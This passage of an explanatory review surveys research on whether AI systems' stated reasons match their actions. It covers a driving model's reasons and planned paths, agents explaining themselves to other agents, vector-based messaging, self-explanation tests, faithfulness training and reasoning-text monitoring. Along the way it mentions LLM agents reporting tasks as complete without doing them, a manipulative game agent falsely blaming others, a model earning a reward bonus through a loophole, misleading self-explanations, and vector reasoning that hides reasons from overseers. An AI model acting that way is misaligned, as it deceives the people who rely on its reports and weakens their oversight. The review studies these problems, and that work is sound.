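This test may be unfair to Alpamayo because it measures left and right from the direction the car was pointing at the start. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend will still end up on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran into this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* when they built automatic monitors for Alpamayo 1.5. All four language models used as judges found mismatches more accurately when given the car's position relative to its lane than when given only coordinates. Yu and colleagues also checked 100 sound reasons by hand and found that the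 path matched 74 of them, much better than a coin toss.

They also summarise other studies, some of which seem more favourable to Alpamayo. One, VLADriveBench, found that reasoning shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION, the fourth model in the editing experiment. This fits the results of that experiment quite well, since changing the content had little effect on ORION. Another study disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path deviated 5.3 times more when the written reason also changed. This is weaker evidence, because a disturbance big enough to change the reason would probably also change the path, even if neither influenced the other.

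### What a passenger, an investigator or a pedestrian could infer

Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and found 50 unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for instance by treating a vehicle in the next lane as the one ahead. If the car planned to carry out 74 of the other 100, a passenger reading the reasons on a screen in the car could take about half of the 150 at face value. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the share is probably higher on an ordinary commute. Reasons for following the car ahead were sound in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were sound in only 16 of 42.

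The screen might also leave out what the passenger wants to know. According to *LaWanle* (2026), when Alpamayo 1.5 was within 25 metres of a turn, only 9.5% to 17% of its texts mentioned the turn. The rest were about the car ahead, a traffic light or a stop. When the text named the wrong side, the car mostly followed the navigation instruction.

Mismatches are useful as a warning, however. When the stated reason was sound, 27% of the paths that didn't match it were unsafe (seven of 26), compared with 3% of those that did (two of 74). The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. A passenger can't react to a six-second plan, so an automatic monitor would have to check for mismatches. It would give many false alarms and miss cases where the reason and the path are wrong in the same way.

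After a crash, an investigator would read the same texts, which NVIDIA suggests help to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. If the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then planned to keep its speed, the text shows that some part of the system had registered the cyclist, which is more than an investigator could learn from most neural networks. But if the text doesn't mention the cyclist, the investigator can conclude very little. In the 66 scenes with painted hazards, the Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 21, and its text also did so in only five of those. So in at least 16 scenes the car reacted sensibly without giving a matching reason.

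Questioning the model afterwards may not help much. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if the scene were different. Across models, answer accuracy was uncorrelated with how well their paths adapted to such changes. An investigator with the recorded images and a copy of the model would learn more from experiments like those of Manalu and colleagues, such as erasing the cyclist to see whether the path changes. Some drives may also leave few written reasons to examine. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small version for use inside vehicles, writes a reason only when needed.

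A pedestrian at a crossing has the most to lose from a wrong inference. None of these studies showed the texts to people on the street, but the available results suggest that cars shouldn't display "Yielding to pedestrian" on the bonnet and that pedestrians should wait until the car slows down. Only three of the eight reasons for yielding that Yu and colleagues examined were sound. In *LaWanle*'s simulated drives, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to keep its current speed whether it had written that it would stop, yield, follow or go.

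## Agents explaining themselves to other agents

The reader of an explanation can also be another agent. A delivery robot in the hospital might tell a second robot, or the LLM agent that assigns supplies to wards, why it is waiting at a junction. Researchers can measure whether such a reader does its own job better with the explanation than without it, which matters more than whether the reader finds the explanation convincing.

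### Advice with a rule attached

In action advising, an experienced RL agent (the teacher) helps a new one (the student) by occasionally telling it what to do. Each piece of advice usually consists of a situation and an action, so the student can reuse it only when exactly the same situation recurs, which may never happen in a large environment. *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the teacher send a reason with each action.

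The reasons are rules, not free text. The researchers use VIPER to turn the teacher's neural network into a decision tree, and the reason for an action is the path through the tree that leads to it. (Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later had an LLM put such paths into words for people.)

Suppose the teacher advises the student, an engineer in a rescue mission, to clear some rubble, with the reason "Rubble here? Yes. Victim here? Yes." The student stores this as the first branch of its own tree. Later it receives "Rubble here? Yes. Victim here? No. Move east." The two paths share their first question, so the student keeps that question and adds only the new branch. It gradually rebuilds the parts of the teacher's tree that it needs. Each rule applies to every situation with the same answers, regardless of where the medic is or what the other rooms contain.

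When a stored rule fits the situation, the student usually follows it. Otherwise, the teacher may give new advice, up to a fixed budget, or the student acts on its own policy, which it is learning by ordinary RL. The student relies on the stored rules less over time, so it can eventually outperform the teacher.

This explanation lets its reader recover a policy more directly than any other discussed so far. The student can't misread the rules, because it and the teacher describe situations with the same features. It also matters less here whether the tree reflects how the teacher's network works, because the tree earned the same average reward as the network, so its rules are good advice either way.

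Guo and colleagues compared student agents that received reasons with those that received only actions, in Pac-Man, simulated robot soccer and two rescue tasks. The agents given reasons reached the teacher's level faster and varied less between runs, although the gain in soccer was slight. In the harder rescue task, they needed about 6,000 training episodes. A rival method that trains the teacher to give better advice needed nearly 12,000, but the researchers had the resources to run it only once.

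The comparison with plain advice is a little unfair, because the budget limits the number of messages and a path contains more information than a single action. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage, since each message achieves more. But a better test of the reasons themselves would give the students who get plain advice a few extra examples in each message.

Reasons also helped students ignore bad advice. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to rescue victims in rooms without rubble, and the student had to work in rooms with rubble. When there was rubble and the teacher's reason didn't involve it, the student rejected the advice and used its own policy. All versions of the method reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes. Students that learned from scratch did not do so consistently, and neither did those that started with a copy of a network trained without rubble.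 A simple check for missing features produced appropriate reliance here, but it would not catch a teacher that took rubble into account and had learned to handle it badly.

### A small language for what agents see

RL agents that work in teams often invent their own codes. They send each other numbers, and training reinforces the messages that help the team, but outsiders can't read them. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) instead taught agents a tiny human-made language. In one task, four agents have to catch two prey on a grid, and each agent sees only the 5×5 squares around it. A hand-written program describes each view by the direction of any visible prey, such as "north". The agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions while they learn to catch the prey.

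In all five tasks, these agents performed better by the end of training than agents using any of three kinds of invented code, and in three tasks they also learned faster. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the invented codes used two or four decimal numbers per message.

Part of the benefit came from learning the language itself. Agents that learned it but never sent a message still did better than silent agents that hadn't, presumably because they had learned from the descriptions what to look for.

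The researchers also formed teams of agents that had trained separately. With most of the invented codes, success fell clearly as the teams became more mixed. Agents using the human-made language also did somewhat worse in mixed teams, but they did best in every combination. However, these partners were only partly unfamiliar to each other, because they had learned the same few words from the same program for the same task. Pairing them with a robot from another manufacturer or an LLM agent would be a harder test.

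The messages also describe what the sender sees rather than explain its decisions. An agent sends "north" because it sees prey there, whether it intends to chase the prey or leave it to a partner. The word therefore gives no information about the sender's policy, just like the line "The left corridor is empty" on every robot's screen. It still helps a partner that can't see the prey, so better teamwork doesn't show that agents have explained themselves to each other.

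A person could use the same channel. When the researchers inserted directions by hand, the agents moved in those directions more often. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to go west.

### RL controllers and LLMs in one factory

All the agents in these two studies were RL agents. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, consider how RL agents and LLMs could run a factory together. They propose three layers:

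1. An LLM talks with the human operator and turns goals, such as finishing a rush order, into subgoals.
2. RL controllers make the frequent decisions for machines and vehicles, guided by the subgoals.
3. Conventional control software and safety hardware prevent dangerous actions.

A supervisor would mainly read messages from the first layer. The controllers in the second layer could also write to each other in ordinary language, which would let the supervisor follow their coordination. But Bahrpeyma and Reichelt advise against this when decisions must be made in under a second, because LLMs are usually too slow, so the supervisor would have no messages to read about those decisions.

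The LLM plans from the operator's goal and a summary of the factory's state, but it doesn't receive the controllers' reasons. If a vehicle stops and the supervisor asks why, the LLM can only infer a reason from this information, much like a language model that captions the delivery robot's camera image. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt warn that a readable reason may not be faithful. They want separate tests for whether the reasons are faithful, whether operators understand them, and when operators override the system.

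This architecture is a proposal, and its designers know of no factory system that has all three layers. Of the nine related studies they assessed, eight tested their systems only in simulation, and the ninth used small tabletop robots for a task unrelated to manufacturing. Some parts of the architecture do exist in other systems. In L2M2, an LLM plans and RL agents carry out its subgoals, reportedly with less than 20% of the training samples that RL agents need on their own. But these subgoals are instructions, which the RL agents can follow without knowing the reasons for them.

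### The missing experiment

Yang and colleagues call explanations vital for "reliable coexistence" among people, RL agents and LLM agents. For the agents, this implies that an RL agent's explanation can improve what an LLM agent does, or the reverse. No published experiment appears to test either direction. The LLMs that read Yang and colleagues' explanations only infer a decision and don't have to act on it. Their household robots did act with help from an LLM's text, but that text may have worked as a plan rather than an explanation.

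*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2024) comes closest to having agents explain themselves to other agents. Three GPT-4 agents, all suspected of a robbery, exchange private messages and then declare each other innocent or guilty. The researchers asked an agent which of two messages it would prefer to send, and sometimes added an explanation to its prompt. The explanation contained estimates, from simulated games, of how each player would fare after each message and whose interests coincide. Agents chose the message with the better estimate 91% of the time with the explanation and 47% without it.

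The 47% reflects message order rather than considered judgement, because agents without the explanation chose whichever message came first in 291 of 300 trials. When the better message came second, agents with the explanation still chose it in 129 of 150 trials, so the explanation clearly changed their choices. But the researchers seem to have used only three pairs of messages repeatedly. The explanation also included the scores that defined the better message, so an agent only had to compare two numbers.

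More importantly, these estimates come from LLM players. Orner and colleagues used the same methods to explain a neural network that plays the board game *Diplomacy*, but their explanations were for human readers. Giving those explanations to an LLM player would provide most of the missing experiment.

LLM agents seem to act on written advice. According to *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), they follow most of a trained advisor's suggestions at least in part. But of two models that had to search for information, one gained most from advice on what to search for, and the other from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. An RL agent's explanation might likewise help one LLM but not another.

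In the opposite direction, LLMs influence RL agents without explaining anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), an LLM writes a program that performs the task, and the RL agent learns from recordings of the program running. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt describe MARLIN, in which robots use an LLM to negotiate plans that guide a learned controller. The plans have less influence as training progresses.

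One obstacle is that RL agents can't normally read. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods need thousands of examples that pair text with experience, so an RL agent would learn nothing from a new message seen once. Their own agent keeps a set of theories about a game's rules and updates them by Bayes' rule, as the onlooker at the junction did with the delivery robot's two possible policies. When a message arrives from an earlier player, a language model estimates, for each theory, how likely a player who believed it would be to write that message. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is much more likely to come from a player who believes that yellow objects kill.

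In ten video games, advice sent as messages helped both people and agents learn faster and take fewer risks, and knowledge passed successfully between people and agents. But the messages describe the game and don't explain why the sender made a particular decision. The agents are also unusual because they plan with explicit theories and use a language model to interpret messages, whereas most RL agents have only a neural network that turns observations into actions.

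This would be fairly easy to test directly in the hospital. The delivery robot could send the LLM agent only its next move, the move with its reason, or the move with a reason from a robot that has a different policy. If the LLM agent planned equally well with the right reason and the wrong one, any improvement would not be due to the explanation.

### Whether agents should use human language

Even if explanations help agents, agents might not have to write them in words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that natural language is a poor fit for LLMs, which work internally with long lists of numbers, called vectors. If agent A turns its internal state h_A into a message f(h_A), agent B has to reconstruct the state from the message:

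$$h_A \;\to\; f(h_A) \;\to\; \hat{h}_B \neq h_A$$

Many states can lead to the same sentence, so the agent receiving it can't know which one the sender was in. Zhou and colleagues expect the resulting misunderstandings to accumulate over a long exchange until the agents no longer work towards the same goal. They also object to the resources that long messages use, and cite evidence that LLM agents sometimes report a task as complete without having done it.

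A description in words loses some information, but this need not do any harm. Toquebiau and colleagues also tested agents that sent each other their raw observations, which contain everything a description could and more, and these agents did worse than those that sent a word or two. Errors need not accumulate either, because B can ask a question or check the facts itself. If A's internal state wrongly represents a task as complete, sending vectors instead of words would pass on the same mistake.

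Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, prefer natural language because it gives agents a shared medium that people can interpret. Zhou and colleagues accept that it helps human oversight. But people can be misled by messages they understand. In a sample game from Orner and colleagues, an agent instructed to be manipulative proposes to a second player that they stick together and blame the third, then declares both other players guilty.

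### Readable answers and unreadable reasons

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which each message consists of six vectors for the explanation and reasoning, followed by a short text with the answer or commitment. During training, the model handles each question twice, once with a written explanation and once with vectors, and learns to reach a similar internal state just before the answer both times. Agents then train with each other's vectors.

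In the main test, three copies of a small language model discussed questions on science, medicine and everyday situations over two rounds:

| Communication between agents | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no special training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 |
| Text, trained on the same data | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors and readable answers | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
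| Vectors only, until the final answer | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

*Average over eight sets of questions. Tokens are words or parts of words.*

The combination was almost as accurate as text, but it used a seventh of the tokens and took about a quarter of the time. Mou and colleagues tested only models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, and the reasoning of larger models may be harder to compress into six vectors.

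It is less clear how much the vectors explain to the other agents. Moderate random noise in the vectors hardly affected accuracy. Mou and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the agents rely mostly on each other's short answers. Testing a variant that keeps the answers but removes the vectors would help settle the question, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

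People would no longer see the agents' reasons. A supervisor could see that an agent changed its answer from B to A after a discussion, but not which argument persuaded it or whether that argument was any good. If the hospital's LLM agent used this design, a nurse who read "Ward 3 first" could check that the supplies arrive there first, but she couldn't tell whether the agent chose Ward 3 because of its patients' needs or because its corridor was empty. She therefore couldn't predict what it would do tomorrow when the corridor is full. Agents that communicate only in text can work with these agents, but they would have the same problem because they see only the answers.

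The nurse could ask for a written explanation, which the trained model can still produce. But the explanation would be new text, not a translation of the vectors, and training only encourages the two to lead to the same answer. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors remain opaque and are very difficult to decode. Readable commitments would still let a supervisor notice when an agent breaks one, but often only after the harm has occurred.

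## Language models explaining their own answers

If the nurse asks the hospital's LLM agent why Ward 3 came first, the model that made the decision also writes the explanation. That explanation might include information about the model's workings that no outside explainer could get by watching it. Or it might only give a good reason for putting Ward 3 first, which any other model could have written. A practical test is to compare how well the nurse predicts tomorrow's deliveries with and without the explanation.

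In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 language models, with other language models playing the nurse's role.

### Predicting the same answer twice

The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon, and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, reads the question and the answer but not the explanation. It then predicts what the first model will say about a similar employee.
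3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar employee, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, so they remove a third of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.933 would give the same score. A negative score means that predictors would have done better without the explanations.

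A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question cannot reach an NSG of 1. For Qwen3-32B, one such model, Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would get an NSG of only 0.78.

The score also depends on which cases count as similar. Researchers have often created cases by inserting random words or changing one fact at a time. This can produce an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month, or a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A strange answer to such a case is weak evidence against the model's explanation of a normal one. Cases can also differ too much from the original. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict how the model would answer whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar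 bill, a reader would also need to know what weight it would give for the dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues therefore looked for similar cases in existing datasets about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and staff turnover. They sorted numbers such as age into ranges, turned each record into a short description, and paired records that differed in at most two features. This allows for features that matter only together and keeps the combinations realistic, although the staff records are synthetic. A seventh set contains computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each set supplied 1,000 pairs.

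Another advantage of these questions is that a predictor couldn't do well just by knowing the correct answers. On the six sets with known answers, the models were right only 39% to 68% of the time on average.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Larger models did better only up to a modest size.

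| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Explanations after which all predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

*Accuracy is the average of five predictors.*

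Without explanations, the predictors expected the models to change their answers too often, and much of the gain comes from correcting this mistake. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B as predictor wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, but a predictor that always expected the answer to stay the same would never make this mistake.

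How much of this predictor's 11.9-point gain came from avoiding false alarms depends on how often the models gave the same answer to both cases, which Mayne and colleagues do not report. If they did so in 65% of pairs, avoiding false alarms would account for 0.65 × 18.4 = 12 points, or all of the gain. If they did so in 80%, it would account for 14.7 points, more than the whole gain, so the explanations would have made the predictor worse at foreseeing real changes. A figure that high is plausible for cases that differ in only one or two features. That would be a problem for the nurse, who most needs to know when the agent will do something different.

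NSG also varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30.4%. A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanations help. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, although its answers were no more likely to be correct when it was confident.

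### The car that should not swerve

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened with 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. Some of these predictors may already have been wrong before reading the explanation, so it didn't necessarily mislead them.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. The car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping the current course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and then broke it in the same way.

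The men die in both versions, so "spare the women" would have predicted these choices better than the stated principle. But each model answered each version only once. Four people die either way, so a model might choose almost at random, and GPT-5.2's explanation for a similar dilemma was that its choice was arbitrary. Asking each model both versions many times would show whether gender made the difference.

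Hidden social bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. When two people in the income data differed in education, a highly misleading explanation was about 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely (the paper gives both figures), whereas differences in sex, race or age had little effect. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned over $50,000, giving her occupation as the main reason, but predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical executive who was Black and divorced. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed at once, it is unclear from this pair which one mattered.

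### Whether models know their own reasons

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
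| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were more useful in every model family, even when stronger models wrote the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer can't get.

The advantage is statistically significant but small. Replacement explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it does not come from self-knowledge. A model's own explanation led to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred than a replacement did.

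One of their examples shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected a new, badly paid saleswoman to leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasised her low salary in a junior job despite her degree. The similar case was a woman with a postgraduate degree who had stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 expected her to stay, while Sonnet expected her to leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers about the second woman when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they saw the other model's explanation instead.

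But Sonnet didn't need to look inside itself to write that explanation. If it treats low pay as the main reason people leave, this view will shape both its explanations and its answers. A human manager with the same view could predict her own judgements just by stating it. Another model that shared Sonnet's opinions could explain Sonnet's answers just as well. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), earlier research on judgements about language found that similarity between models largely explained this kind of advantage. Mayne and colleagues could have tested this with explanations from models in the same family, but they excluded them.

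The models' reasoning text is another possible source of their advantage, since a model can consult it when writing an explanation. It can't be the only one, because the Gemma 3 models produce no such text and still had an advantage, though the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept their advantage when the researchers turned reasoning off.

The comparison also put the outside models at a disadvantage, because each explained its own answer and had no information about the model whose behaviour the predictors had to guess. An explainer that had studied a thousand of Sonnet's past answers might do much better. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that external methods "cannot replicate" the advantage.

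*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger comparison by Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. It may have worked out internally what it would answer and then reported that, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. This would be a real form of access, but the hospital's agent could use self-simulation to predict that it would choose Ward 3 without having access to its reasons.

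Other tests have found no advantage. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. Models can sometimes report whether their temperature is high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that these reports follow the style of the text. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the same text guesses just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable.

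### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth tested human readers as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, saw GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

After seeing the explanations, people's prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The improvement in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, so the explanations mainly made people surer of predictions that were still wrong more than a third of the time.

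An explanation may not help when it gives several reasons without indicating which one decided the answer. GPT-4 said no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that the Oscars have a different shape and weight, but also that they are awards rather than targets and would probably get damaged. The follow-up asked whether they could replace the pins if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The alteration removes the first objection but leaves the others. Explanations helped more when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up.

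Some explanations distracted people. One compared a mail carrier's job with more dangerous ones, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

The language models that served as judges seemed to benefit much more. Explanations raised the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points on average and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. But unlike the people, the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong answer. The table shows one typical condition, with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5.

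| Judge | Questions it attempted | Correct when it attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2% → 77.2% | 80.8% → 85.4% | 35.8% → 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.1% → 79.9% | 82.6% → 86.8% | 48.8% → 69.3% |

*Without → with the explanation.*

Most of the improvement comes from judges attempting more questions. The improvement has some value because their extra guesses were usually right, but it isn't comparable with the human result. On follow-ups of the same type, people's accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

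Mayne and colleagues also found smaller gains for stronger predictors, in a test where predictors had to answer every time. Explanations added about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11 or 12 for three weaker predictors. The stronger predictors made fewer errors to begin with, but explanations also removed a smaller share of those errors, about 23% compared with at least 33%. An agent's explanations may therefore help a capable monitoring model less than these averages suggest. People do not fit the pattern, since they hardly improved despite having plenty of room to do so.

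### Training models to state what changed their answers

Ordinary training may already make explanations more useful. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG in versions of Olmo 3 released from each stage of its training. NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned from large amounts of text, then rose during the later stages that turned it into an assistant.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train faithfulness directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. For example, the question might be why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With "secretly" inserted before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly"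 if the word changed the answer and leave it out otherwise.

The researchers tested three hypotheses on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3:

1. A model can learn from examples to detect which insertions change its answers.
2. With RL, it can learn to mention those insertions and omit the others.
3. What it learns carries over to new datasets and to other kinds of insertion.

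For the second hypothesis, the model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the correlation between influence and mention:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where a and b count the influential insertions that the model did and did not mention, and c and d count the same for insertions without influence. Suppose there are 50 insertions of each kind, and the model mentions 40 of the influential ones and 10 of the others. The score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500 = 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would get no credit.

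Llama and Qwen both learned to detect influential insertions, with correlations rising from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But this didn't make them disclose the influence when asked to explain their answers. They often gave generic statements instead, such as that the inserted word had no effect. RL improved disclosure, raising the correlation to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with single inserted words, and to as much as 0.664 with hints such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer.

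The skill carried over well to new datasets, where the best score was 0.691, but poorly to other kinds of insertion. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints after training on single words, and neither model showed transfer from hints to single words. The scores for hints need checking because the paper gives identical figures for detection and disclosure, including the 0.691.

A more serious problem is that the labels for which insertions mattered came from the models before training. If "secretly" changed the original model's answer but no longer affects the trained one, training still rewards mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but contradict themselves about whether the final test also used the original models' answers. If it did, the scores don't show that the explanations fit the trained models. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because it found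 that models trained on fixed explanations described their own changed behaviour better than those explanations did.

The reward also depends only on whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so "The word 'secretly' made no difference" would count as a mention. Even with a perfect score, an explanation could still be wrong about everything else that led to the answer.

### Better labels without better evidence

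In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak. It should join in only when it can help in one of five ways, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. The assistant reasons in writing before each decision, so a reader can see its stated reason.

The model's stated reasons matched the dataset's labels in 37.8% of cases before RL, 42.5% after RL with a reward for correct decisions, and 47.4% when the reward also encouraged the model to depend on its reasoning. But the labels record why the conversation needed help, and the model could have decided to speak for some other reason.

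Mendi and Bent looked for the model's internal reasons using probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the probes agreed more with its stated reason than with the label. But by then its internal activity contained the text it had just written, so the probes may only have recovered that text. When the probes were applied before the model began reasoning, the agreement largely disappeared, and RL made no difference. The model may settle on a reason only as it writes, so its stated reasons might still be faithful, but the rise in matching labels is not evidence that they are.

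The reward for depending on reasoning did not achieve even its immediate aim. The model earned a bonus if a correct decision would have been different with its reasoning cut short. But cutting the text also disrupts the usual format, and without any reasoning the model speaks at almost every opportunity. Replacing the removed reasoning with meaningless filler changed even more decisions. The model could therefore earn the bonus by relying on the presence of text rather than its content. Similarly, deleting the reason given by the driving model AutoVLA changed its path more than a wrong reason did. Using filler as the comparison, Mendi and Bent found that the reasoning's content had a modest effect on decisions and that the bonus did not measurably increase this effect.

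### Training on the results of experiments

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues test possible reasons for a language model's answer by changing the prompt. In one case, a function called randomNum had parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

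The researchers had an LLM find thousands of such oddities and run the experiments. They trained models to answer questions like "If the parameters were renamed, would your answer change?" The trained models did better on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on tests with planted hints. Training on planted hints usually carries over less well to general questions. One method the paper cites gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on general questions.

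Training the models to write open-ended explanations from the same experiments gave weaker, mixed results, although such explanations would be more valuable. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who already thinks to ask whether the parameter names caused the mistake could rename them and run the model again. An open-ended explanation could identify the names as the cause before anyone suspected them.

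## Reasoning text as an explanation that overseers read

The reasoning text that the hospital's LLM agent writes before deciding can influence its decision, unlike the explanation the nurse gets when she asks afterwards why Ward 3 came first. On a hard task, the agent may need the reasoning text to reach a decision.

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains why language models write out their reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, which researchers call its depth. To do more, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step, much as people do long division on paper.

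Suppose the agent has to share 30 infusion sets among eight wards that use them at different rates. It will probably write in its notes that Ward 3 runs out in two hours, because later steps depend on that number. A nurse who reads the notes therefore sees part of the calculation. If the agent only had to choose between a full ward and an empty one, it could decide without notes, and any notes it wrote might give a sensible reason that had no effect on the choice.

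Reasoning text is useful to overseers, who are often other language models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a text can leave out most of what led to a decision and still reveal the part that matters to the overseer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK government, describes monitoring reasoning text as a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

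### Hints that went unmentioned

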